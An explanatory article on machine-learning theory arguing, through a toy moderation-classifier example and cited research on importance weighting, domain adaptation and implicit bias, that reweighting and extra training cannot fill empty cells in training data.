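# Why loss reweighting and extra training cannot repair gaps in data coverage

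## What are coverage gaps, reweighting and extra training?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and benign messages, using a rule it learns from labelled examples. It has a coverage gap when a kind of input that occurs in use is missing from its training data, or is so rare there that the examples don't determine how to classify it. A classifier can have a coverage gap and still do very well on all other inputs.

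Developers who discover such a failure often change the training instead of the data. They make some of the existing examples count for more (reweighting), show those examples more often (oversampling), or train for longer. These changes take little effort because nobody has to find or label new examples. Whether they help depends on what the data already contain.

### Training as minimising an average

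Training begins with a loss function, which turns each prediction into a number: small if the prediction matches the label, large if it does not. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the empirical error of a model f on n labelled examples as the average of these numbers:

empirical error = (1/n) × ( ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

Here x is an input, y its correct label and ℓ the loss. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the model that makes this average as small as possible. For a neural network, the training program does this in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the loss on that batch would change with each of the network's parameters) and adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

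We want a low average loss on old examples because we hope it carries over to new inputs. This assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same kinds of things appearing in the same proportions. If they don't, we can't conclude anything about the new inputs without a further assumption, according to *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Inputs from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

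### A moderation classifier with an empty cell

Suppose a company trains a moderation classifier on 1,000 messages. Each message is harmful or benign, and its form is plain or disguised, which gives four cells. "Disguised" means only that the form is unusual, so harmless role-play counts as disguised and benign. The numbers are invented, and a real safety classifier learns from far more messages of far more kinds, but four cells are enough to show the problem.

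| Kind of message | Training examples | Situation | Answer under the rule "disguised means harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, benign | 900 | Common cell | Benign (right) |
| Disguised, harmful | 90 | Common cell | Harmful (right) |
| Plain, harmful | 10 | Rare cell | Benign (wrong) |
| Disguised, benign | 0 | Empty cell | Harmful (wrong, but no training example shows it) |

The rule in the last column does not depend on a message's content. It flags every disguised message and passes every plain one, yet it gets 990 of the 1,000 training messages right. A rule based on content would get all 1,000 right. The good moderation rule is therefore only one percentage point more accurate than the bad one on these training messages, a difference of ten messages.

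In this table, content is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label in training and in use. Form is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divide their data into groups of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. They judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The rule "disguised means harmful" has a worst-group accuracy of zero on the training messages because it misses all ten of the plain harmful ones.

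Their best-known test case, Waterbirds, has nearly the same structure. It consists of bird pictures labeled water bird or land bird, and the spurious feature is whether the background is water or land. Most water birds appear over water. The rarest combination of bird and background makes up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, close to the ten messages in a thousand here. The standard version has no empty cell, meaning every combination appears in the training data.

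In mathematical terms, the empty cell is outside the training distribution's support, the set of inputs to which the distribution gives more than zero probability. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines support over pairs of an input and a label, and lists four ways in which the training support and the support in use can relate: they can match, the training support can be wider, the support in use can be wider, or the two can partly overlap. If users do send harmless role-play, the support in use is wider than that of the 1,000 messages.

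Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a square divided into a two-by-two grid and filled with red and blue points. The training data cover only the left two squares, while the test data cover all four. A method that reweights the training data did well on the whole grid with one arrangement of the colours and failed completely with another. In both runs the weights applied only to points on the left, so success on the right depended on whether the colours there happened to continue the pattern from the left.

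A cell can have a count of zero even if its probability is not zero. If one message in 5,000 were disguised and benign, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about four times in five. This makes no difference to the classifier, because it learns from the sample, which has no examples in that cell.

### Reweighting, resampling and more epochs

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each chosen example by a number w before taking the average:

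weighted error = (1/n) × ( w₁ × ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

A common method, which Sagawa and colleagues study, divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. In the moderation example, a plain benign message gets a weight of about 1.1, a disguised harmful one about 11, and a plain harmful one 100, so the three groups contribute equally to the total loss. The rule "disguised means harmful" is right on 99% of the unweighted data but only 67% of the weighted data, because it fails on plain harmful messages, which now carry a third of the weight. Disguised benign messages are absent from the data, so their weight would be one divided by zero, and they have no loss for a weight to multiply.

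Oversampling reaches the same balance by repetition. The developer shows the model each of the ten plain harmful messages ninety times as often as each plain benign message, instead of multiplying the loss on the harmful ones. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the two methods have the same expected gradient, so on average they push the model in the same direction.

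Reweighting and oversampling differ in how noisy their parameter updates are. A heavily weighted example appears rarely but moves the parameters a lot, while a repeated example appears often and moves them a little each time. An and colleagues analyze a toy problem in which two groups make up 40% and 60% of the population but 90% and 10% of the sample. The under-sampled group needs a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6, which makes its term in the formula for the gradient's variance six times what it would be under resampling. In one simulation, reweighted training started near the better of two solutions and ended at the worse one, while resampled training stayed near the better one. This is a practical reason to prefer oversampling, but it doesn't affect which cells contain examples.

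Subsampling instead discards examples from the common groups until the groups are balanced. Here that would keep ten messages from each of the three groups that have any, thirty in all, and discard the other 970.

Developers also combine these tools, and sometimes upweight the common cases instead of the rare ones. Google's *Datasets*, a page of its introductory course, describes a dataset of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. The method keeps only 8 of the sunflowers, so that each batch contains enough roses to learn from. It then upweights those 8 by multiplying their loss by 25, so that the model doesn't overestimate how common roses are.

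Extra training means more epochs, or passes through the whole training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a training set of 1,000 examples split into batches of 50, which takes 20 steps per epoch. With the moderation data, a batch of 50 would contain an average of 0.5 plain harmful messages. After a hundred epochs, the network has processed the same ten plain harmful messages a hundred times each and still hasn't processed any disguised benign messages.

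People train for longer because it lowers the training loss, at least for a while. With early stopping, the developer instead ends training before the model has fully fitted its data, usually when the loss on a held-back validation set begins to rise. But a validation set drawn from the same source as the training data will probably have the same empty cell, in which case the validation loss doesn't measure how well the model handles disguised benign messages.

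### Rare cases and absent cases

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) measures coverage by counting the records that match each combination of attributes, or cell. A cell is uncovered if its count falls below a threshold, and the paper cites a statistical rule of thumb of about 30. The ten plain harmful messages would fall below that threshold. But no single threshold can be right for every problem, because ten examples may be plenty if harmful messages closely resemble one another and far too few if they don't.

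Asudeh and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as a cell gains records. They trained a simple classifier to predict which criminal defendants had re-offended, using the COMPAS dataset published by the news organisation ProPublica. Of the 100 Hispanic women in the data, they set 20 aside for testing and trained five versions of the classifier with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the others. With none, accuracy on the test women was below 50%. It rose as the researchers added records, and the gains began to flatten at around 40. Overall accuracy was 76% in all five versions, so a developer who watched only that figure would have seen no change. With only 20 women in the test set, each prediction changes their accuracy by five percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve is not very reliable. It is harder to dismiss the finding that accuracy rose for Hispanic women while overall accuracy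 stayed the same.

The same dataset shows the limit of weighting a rare cell. It contains two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. If a developer gave those two records a hundred times their normal weight, the classifier would fit them more closely and might well predict that every widowed Hispanic defendant will re-offend. But the data would contain no more information about the rest of that group than before.

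Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compositional Risk Minimization* that an empty cell is a different problem from a small one. They deleted one of the four groups in Waterbirds from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for each group in turn. One of the methods they tried was group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), a relative of reweighting that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. With all four groups present, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary training. With a group missing, it lost this advantage, averaging 42.3% compared with 43.0% for ordinary training.

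On CelebA, however, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, GroupDRO stayed well ahead of ordinary training when a group was missing. It fell from 91.0% to 67.8%, while ordinary training scored 39.0%. A model that Mahajan and colleagues built to combine separate contributions from the label and the background still reached 78.7% on Waterbirds with a group missing. It relied on an assumption about how those contributions add up rather than on weighting examples.

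A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and sorted the datasets by the type of problem they had. Rebalancing the last stage of the model, which turns internal features into an answer, raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with a spurious feature and by 11.9 points on those with uneven numbers of labels. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes that were absent from training. Some of these gaps are more severe than the one in the moderation example, where the training data includes disguised messages and benign messages but none that are both.

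### What a coverage gap is not

Several other faults produce similar symptoms. Label noise means examples are present but mislabeled, as when a reviewer marks a harmful message benign. Class imbalance means one label is much more common than another, as with the 900 benign and 100 harmful messages here. A dataset with equal numbers of both can still have an empty cell. Underfitting means the model does badly even on its own training examples, whereas a model with a coverage gap may get every one of them right.

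Suppose the 1,000 messages stay fixed and the developer can choose any weights and any number of epochs. Those choices will change the classifier's parameters, so they may change its answers on any message, including harmless role-play, but the answers can as easily get worse as better. The question is therefore in which of the three situations (a common cell, a rare cell with ten examples, an empty cell with none) reweighting or more epochs can improve the answers because of something in the data rather than by luck.

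## Why can a weight not stand in for a missing example?

Reweighting has a sound mathematical justification. If developers know how often each kind of input occurs in training and in use, they can weight the training losses so that their average estimates the average loss in use. This works only if every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in training, so it works for the rare cell but not for the empty one.

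### Importance weighting and its support condition

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the training distribution, q(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it. The developer wants to make this quantity small:

loss in use = sum over all x of q(x) × ℓ(x)

But the training examples occur with probability p(x), not q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

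loss in use = sum over all x of p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is now an average over the training distribution, with each input weighted by q(x)/p(x). An input that is ten times as common in use as in training gets a weight of 10. This method, called importance weighting, relies on two assumptions. The first is that a given input has the same correct label in training and in use, which researchers call covariate shift because only the inputs change. The second, called the support condition, is that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Otherwise, the second formula divides by zero.

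Kimura and Hino trace the idea to importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Shimodaira (2000) applied it to fitting models under covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira found that, for large samples, q(x)/p(x) is the best weight if the model is too simple to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Otherwise, equal weights are best. The method is still widely used, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes it as a principled way to correct a change of distribution.

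Fang and colleagues prove what happens when the support condition fails. For the usual loss functions, which never reach exactly zero, the weighted training loss is then always lower than the loss in use, and the difference is the loss on the missing inputs. Suppose that each of the four cells in the moderation example makes up a quarter of the messages in use. Then:

loss in use = weighted training loss + 0.25 × average loss in the empty cell

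A classifier that is nearly perfect on the three filled cells has a weighted training loss close to zero, however it classifies harmless role-play. Its error rate in use could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

Some variants of the method assign the empty cell a finite weight. Kimura and Hino describe one that divides by a mixture of p(x) and q(x) instead of p(x) alone. With an even mixture, the weight of the empty cell is 0.25/0.125, or 2. But the training data contain no message from that cell to weight, so the cell still adds nothing to the loss.

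### What a large weight costs

The rare cell meets the support condition, but weighting it makes the estimate noisier. If each of the three filled cells makes up a third of the messages in use, the importance weights are a third of the balancing weights given earlier, or about 0.37 for a plain benign message, 3.7 for a disguised harmful one and 33.3 for a plain harmful one.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives a measure of the cost. Take a set of independent measurements with equal variance and give them fixed, unequal weights. Their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over a smaller number of measurements:

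effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the moderation example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 12,470, so the 1,000 weighted messages have an effective sample size of 1,000,000/12,470, or about 80. The ten plain harmful messages contribute 89% of the sum of squares, so the estimate depends heavily on which ten the developer happened to collect. The figure of 80 is only rough, because the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the measurements, and here a message's cell sets its weight and probably affects its loss too.

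Effective sample sizes can be much lower than this. In one example, Owen wanted to estimate the chance that a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days. In his first attempt, he simulated 10,000 projects with every task's average duration multiplied by four, then used weights to correct for the change. The effective sample size was about 4.9, and one project had 43% of the total weight.

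*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) connects this noise to the distance between the two distributions. It shows that the variance of the weights equals d₂ − 1, where d₂ is the average of q(x)/p(x) over the inputs in use. (d₂ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order two, a standard measure of distance.) For the three equalised cells, d₂ is the average of 0.37, 3.7 and 33.3, or about 12.5. Dividing the 1,000 messages by 12.5 again gives an effective sample size of 80.

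Cortes and colleagues prove upper bounds on a model's error that grow with d₂. For a single fixed rule with losses between 0 and 1, and with the moderation weights, the loss in use exceeds the weighted training loss by at most about 0.34, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 messages drawn directly from the distribution in use, the same formula gives about 0.08. They also prove a lower bound that grows with d₂, so a better proof could not remove the dependence.

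One experiment showed the problem on a two-dimensional classification task in which the training inputs and the inputs in use both followed mixtures of bell curves. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as those in use, the model learned the task fairly quickly with weighted training. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. Bell curves are above zero everywhere, so both versions met the support condition. But in the narrower version, training points far from the centre were so rare and had such large weights that a few of them could determine the result.

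Developers can limit the noise by making the weights less extreme, but this biases the estimate. One method that Kimura and Hino describe raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the moderation example increases the effective sample size from 80 to about 606, but the plain harmful messages then carry about 7% of the total weight instead of a third. Capping the largest weights has a similar drawback. When Cortes and colleagues capped the top 1% in their experiment, performance got worse because those large weights were correct.

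These problems grow without limit as a cell gets rarer. In the earlier case, harmless role-play makes up one message in 5,000 in the training distribution. Suppose it makes up a quarter of the messages in use. The support condition holds, and the correct weight is 1,250. Four out of five samples contain no harmless role-play, so the weighted loss leaves it out entirely. Most of the remaining samples will contain one such message, which counts for five times as much as the whole cell should. These errors cancel out over many samples, which is why statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but a developer usually has only one sample.

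The effective sample size doesn't show the problem either. For a sample with no harmless role-play, it is still 80, because the formula uses only the weights of messages that are present. Dividing 1,000 by the true d₂, which includes the nearly empty cell, gives about 3. Much of the theory does not cover such cases because, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), it assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the developer knows it exactly.

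### Two rules that no weighting can separate

Reweighting also fails on the empty cell for a reason unrelated to noise. Two moderation rules, "block harmful content" and "block harmful content or disguised form", illustrate the problem.

| Kind of message | Training examples | "Block harmful content" | "Block harmful content or disguised form" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless content | 900 | Pass | Pass |
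| Disguised, harmful content | 90 | Block | Block |
| Plain, harmful content | 10 | Block | Block |
| Disguised, harmless content | 0 | Pass | Block |

Unlike the cruder rule "disguised means harmful", both of these rules get all 1,000 training messages right, so a heavy weight on the plain harmful ones can't expose either of them. The argument has four premises:

1. The two rules give the same answer, and so have the same loss, on every training message.
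2. The weights and the number of epochs only change how much, and how often, the losses on those 1,000 messages count.
3. Either rule could be the correct one. One company might want harmless role-play to get through, while another might block all disguised messages because its reviewers can't check them reliably.
4. Nothing apart from the training data favours one rule over the other.

The two rules have the same loss on every training example, so their weighted errors are equal for any choice of weights. This is also true of methods like GroupDRO that adjust the weights during training. Another epoch repeats the same 1,000 comparisons, and even a million new messages from the three filled cells would not separate the rules, because their losses are equal on those messages too. Different weights may still change which of the two rules a network learns, since they change the path that training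 takes, but no example makes the correct rule more likely.

Suppose 25% of the messages in use fall in the empty cell. The company may want those messages to pass, or it may want them blocked. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner produces the same classifier. (If training involves chance, each possible classifier has the same probability in both cases.) If the classifier blocks a share b of the disguised harmless messages, this cell adds 0.25 × b to its error rate in the first case and 0.25 × (1 − b) in the second. The average of the two is 12.5% for any value of b, and mistakes in the other cells can only increase the average error rate.

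A learner can do better in one world only by doing worse in the other. The rule "block harmful content" makes no errors in the first world but misclassifies 25% of messages in the second. A classifier that decides at random misclassifies 12.5% in both. No learner can guarantee an error rate below 12.5% without information about which world it is in.

### Which assumptions can break the tie?

The premise that nothing but the data favours either rule is the weakest of the four, because the developer normally knows what the company wants. If there is a 90% chance that harmless role-play should pass, a classifier that always passes it has an expected error of only 2.5%. The two-rules argument doesn't rule out such a low error, but the information needed to achieve it has to come from somewhere other than the weights.

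A model's built-in assumptions can also supply the answer for a missing example. A simple model might score each message by adding a starting value, an amount for harmful content and an amount for disguised form, with a target of 0 for messages that should pass and 1 for messages to block. Plain harmless messages set the starting value to 0, plain harmful ones set the amount for content to 1, and disguised harmful ones set the amount for form to 0. The model therefore gives a disguised harmless message a score of 0 and lets it pass, even though it trained on no such messages. Any positive weights on the training examples would give the same result.

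This model fills the gap because it can't represent the other rule exactly, so choosing it excluded that rule before training began. Blocking for content or form requires scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which can't be produced by adding one amount for content and another for form. If the company did want to block all disguised messages, this model would be wrong about every message in the empty cell. The example also gives the model a clean measure of content, which a classifier reading raw text would have to learn.

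Tian (2024) shows more generally that if the true relationship is linear everywhere, a linear model fitted without weights on one distribution also predicts well on another, with an excess error that shrinks as the training set grows. This agrees with Shimodaira's finding that equal weights are best when the model can represent the true relationship.

Fang and colleagues' two-by-two grid shows the risk of relying on such an assumption. They assume that the classifier extends its pattern from the training squares to the missing ones in the simplest way, with a straight boundary. In the arrangement where reweighting failed, the colours on the right were the reverse of those on the left, so extending the boundary this way gives 50% accuracy over the whole grid, no better than guessing. Their method avoids the problem by adding labelled examples from the missing squares to the training data,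 and one point per missing square was enough in this simple task. Later evidence is more mixed on whether large models' built-in assumptions fill real gaps.

Some widely used assumptions are too weak to determine how the missing inputs should be labelled. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from use, which is more than the moderation developer has. It considers three assumptions: that labels stay the same for a given input, that the two input distributions are similar, and that some available rule has a low error on both. The first assumption combined with only one of the others is not enough. For any learner and any amount of data, the inputs in use can be labelled so that, at least half the time, the learner gets at least half of them wrong.

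Their proof also uses two possible worlds. The training inputs lie on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, and the inputs in use lie on the even-numbered points. Since no input occurs in both sets, the assumption that labels don't change holds however the even points are labelled. In one world they are all labelled 1 and in the other they are all labelled 0, so any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. The moderation bound comes from applying the same argument to a quarter of the inputs.

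Earlier work showed that success is guaranteed when the distributions in training and in use are similar and one rule works on both. "Similar" means that any set of inputs on which two candidate rules disagree has nearly the same probability in training and in use. The moderation example doesn't meet this condition, because the rules disagree on the empty cell, which makes up 0% of the training distribution and 25% of the messages in use.

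Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks. Reweighting corrects the learner's predictions in one and makes them wrong in the other. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose a cut-off, labelling everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. In one version, training inputs are spread evenly, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, but all inputs in use lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 because that makes the fewest mistakes, so it labels every input in use 0. Reweighted training concentrates on the examples above 0.9 and labels every input in use 1.

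If the true labels are 1 when the model is used, reweighting is always right and ordinary training is always wrong, and if they are 0, the results are reversed. Because of how the odd and even points are used, the second case does not change the labels of inputs the learner has already seen. The learner has the same labelled and unlabelled data in both cases, so it cannot tell whether reweighting will help.

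### The same limit in surveys and causal inference

Survey statisticians have a similar rule. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, state that an unbiased estimate of a population average, of the standard weighted kind, exists only if every member of the population has some chance of being in the sample. If some people have no chance, an estimate that is accurate for everyone else has this bias:

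bias = share of people left out × (average of those covered − average of those left out)

Suppose a web survey asks whether people shop online. If 10% of the population has no internet access and 80% of the rest shop online, the survey will estimate 80% when the true figure is 72%. Giving more weight to older or poorer respondents won't correct this, because every respondent has internet access.

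Chen and colleagues call this case deterministic undercoverage and distinguish it from stochastic undercoverage, where chance decides who is left out. A survey of shoppers at local shopping centres may miss many of a region's consumers, but standard weighting methods still apply if each consumer had a reasonable chance of visiting. Chen and colleagues also examine remedies for people with no chance of selection, including a follow-up sample that measures the missing answers directly.

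In causal inference, the corresponding condition is positivity, which requires every kind of patient being studied to have a non-zero chance of receiving each treatment being compared. One common method weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, so a probability of zero again means dividing by zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. Hospitals that follow this rule have no records of such patients receiving the drugs, however many records they collect.

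Researchers can leave such patients out and analyse the rest, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that restricting or reweighting the sample changes the question being answered. A stroke study limited to the first 24 hours estimates the drug's effect only for early arrivals. Likewise, a moderation test on the three filled cells can measure accuracy on those cells precisely, but it does not measure the error rate on harmless role-play.

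## What does reweighting change in a network that fits all its training data?

Loss weights matter most when a model can't fit all its training data. A straight line can't pass through every point on a curve, for example, and the weights determine which points it misses by more. But large neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Such a model doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, so the weights may have little effect on the finished model, even for rare cases that the data do contain.

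### Two examples and three parameters

A small regression problem shows how this happens. The model multiplies each of three input features by its own parameter and adds the results. There are two training examples.

| Example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |

The third feature is zero in both examples, so it stands for a property that never occurs in the training data. Training starts with all three parameters at zero and minimises half the squared error. Each step of gradient descent makes this change:

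change in parameters = −(learning rate) × [ w_A × (error on A) × (1, 0, 0) + w_B × (error on B) × (1, 1, 0) ]

Here the error is the prediction minus the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters after two steps are (0.18, −0.01, 0) with equal weights and (0.9, −0.1, 0) if A has ten times the weight of B. After 100 steps they are much closer, at (0.985, −0.976, 0) with equal weights and (1.000, −1.000, 0) with unequal ones. Both runs approach (1, −1, 0).

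Fitting A requires the first parameter to be 1, and fitting B then requires the second to be −1. The third stays at zero because every update is a linear combination of the two inputs, and both have a zero in third place. Any positive weights lead to the same end point, as long as the learning rate is small enough for training to converge.

Suppose the trained model is then given the input (1, 0, 1). It predicts 1, whatever the loss weights were and whatever the correct answer is. If the third parameter had started at 0.7 instead of zero, it would have stayed at 0.7 under any loss weights, and the prediction would be 1.7.

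The weights would matter if the problem changed in either of two ways. Giving B a weight of exactly zero would remove it from the data, and training would then end at (1, 0, 0). Alternatively, if a third example had the same input as A but a target of 0, no model could fit both, and the first parameter would settle at A's share of their combined weight, which is 0.75 if A has weight 3 and the third example has weight 1.

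Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their "generalised reweighting" covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including methods like GroupDRO that change the weights at every step. The theorem applies to linear models with squared loss, and it requires that no training input be a weighted sum of the others. If the training error goes to zero, the final parameters depend on the training examples and the starting point but not on the weights. The proof uses the span argument. With n such inputs, the updates can move the parameters only within an n-dimensional space, and exactly one point in that space fits all n examples.

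They also show that the training error does go to zero if the learning rate is small and each weight settles at some positive value. As a check, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually use a different loss, the logistic loss. For one example, it is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's score for the correct label, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. This loss gets closer to zero as u grows but never reaches it. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always reduces the loss further, so no finite parameters minimize it and they keep growing during training. The label the model chooses depends only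 on the direction of the parameters.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) identifies that direction. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the loss function has no explicit term for margin width, and the training procedure itself selects this boundary from the many that fit the data.

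The loss shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so an example with a score of 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the gradient as one with a score of 10. As all the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, account for almost all of the gradient and therefore determine where the boundary goes.

The same exponential makes weights fade. For large scores the loss is close to e^(−u), and a weight w changes it to:

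w × e^(−u) = e^(−(u − ln w))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the example's score. That change is big when scores are around 5 and negligible when they are around 500.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as putting 100 copies of it in the dataset. The copies all lie at the same point, so neither the weight nor oversampling changes which boundary has the widest margin.

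Suppose a moderation model has one input, a harmfulness score, and two training messages, a benign one at 0 and a harmful one at 1. The widest-margin cut-off is 0.5. If the harmful message has a weight of 100, training with exponential loss and a learning rate of 0.01 puts the cut-off at about 0.35 after 100,000 steps and about 0.42 after 100 million, still moving very slowly towards 0.5. Soudry and colleagues prove that the distance to the widest-margin direction generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps.

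So a developer can't tell from the limit alone how much effect the weights will have after a realistic amount of training. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) studied how training approaches that limit. They found that for linear models on separable data, the weights change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Training can converge faster if the examples nearest the final boundary have the largest weights. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights do affect the final solution.

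Xu and colleagues extend part of the result for linear models to neural networks. They consider networks that can separate the training data, with loss weights that are neither zero nor infinite and a penalty on large parameters that shrinks towards zero. The best solution then reaches the same maximum margin for any choice of loss weights. Their proof excludes networks with bias terms, which most real networks have. The result is also weaker than the linear one, because two networks can have the same maximum margin and still disagree on some new inputs.

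### How quickly do weights fade in practice?

Byrd and Lipton tested the idea on ordinary networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained image classifiers for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. They then counted how many new images each network labelled as dogs.

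Early in training, networks with a heavier weight on dogs predicted more dogs, as expected. This effect faded over the epochs, and by the end there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of images the network classified as dogs. The same happened with cars and trucks, and with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent to which Soudry and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. It also happened with 5% of the training images deliberately mislabelled, because the network could still fit all the training data.

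The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same loss weights but different random starting points. The comparison slightly favors the first group because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Still, it suggests that changing the loss weights by a factor of thousands made no more difference than changing the random seed.

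They also showed these networks images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships and frogs, which were absent from training. Networks trained with different weightings agreed on 74% of these images, and networks trained from different random starts agreed on 71%. This experiment shows that the weights gave the developers no more control over unfamiliar images than over familiar ones. It doesn't measure accuracy, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is a correct label for a ship.

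Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the trained networks favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. This is consistent with the regression example, in which deleting B changed the solution but reducing its weight didn't.

Their text experiment is probably the closest to a safety classifier. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. A developer who fine-tunes a moderation model for three epochs may therefore see a real effect from weights, so this research is not proof that weights never have an effect in large models.

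### Very wide networks

The strongest theoretical result for neural networks is another theorem by Zhai and colleagues. They compare a network trained with any generalised reweighting method to one trained normally from the same starting point. As the layers get wider, the difference between the two networks' final outputs shrinks to zero for any test input up to a fixed size, whether or not it resembles the training data.

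Each parameter in a very wide network barely moves during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients at its initial parameters. The proof applies the span argument to those features.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The network is fully connected and has a smooth activation function, which rules out the widely used ReLU.
- Training uses squared loss and a small learning rate, and continues without early stopping.
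- The weight on each example settles at a positive value.
- The starting gradients for the training examples are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

Real networks violate some of these assumptions, and the most serious violation is probably of the one about width. Ordinary networks learn new internal features during training, while the wide networks in the theorem mostly keep the ones they started with. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer. They also couldn't extend this theorem to the logistic loss without a penalty on large parameters, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

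Where the theorem does apply, it covers both the empty cell and the rare cell in the moderation example. The reweighted network and the ordinary network would give nearly the same score to a harmless role-play message. That score might be right or wrong, but the developer could not change it by changing the loss weights.

### Stopping before the weights fade

If the effect of weights fades as training continues, stopping early can help. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40. It separated common digits from rare ones by step 150 and only began to tell the two rare digits apart at step 183. With weights, it learned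 all these distinctions at similar rates and had made balanced progress by step 70.

To explain the order, they replace the network with a much simpler model in which each training example has its own freely adjustable vector instead of features computed by a network. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its singular value, which measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the table of training labels. For a distinction between two equally common classes, the singular value is the square root of the number of examples in each class.

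Let R be the number of examples in a common class divided by the number in a rare one. The delay between learning the first distinction and the last, as a multiple of the time taken to learn the first, is:

delay under ordinary training = √R − 1

The delay is about 2.2 for R = 10 and 9 for R = 100. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then weight each class by one over the square root of its frequency, a milder correction than full balancing. This reduces the delay to about 0.13 for R = 10, and it never exceeds 0.41 for any R. Both versions reach the same solution, so the weights change only the order in which the model learns.

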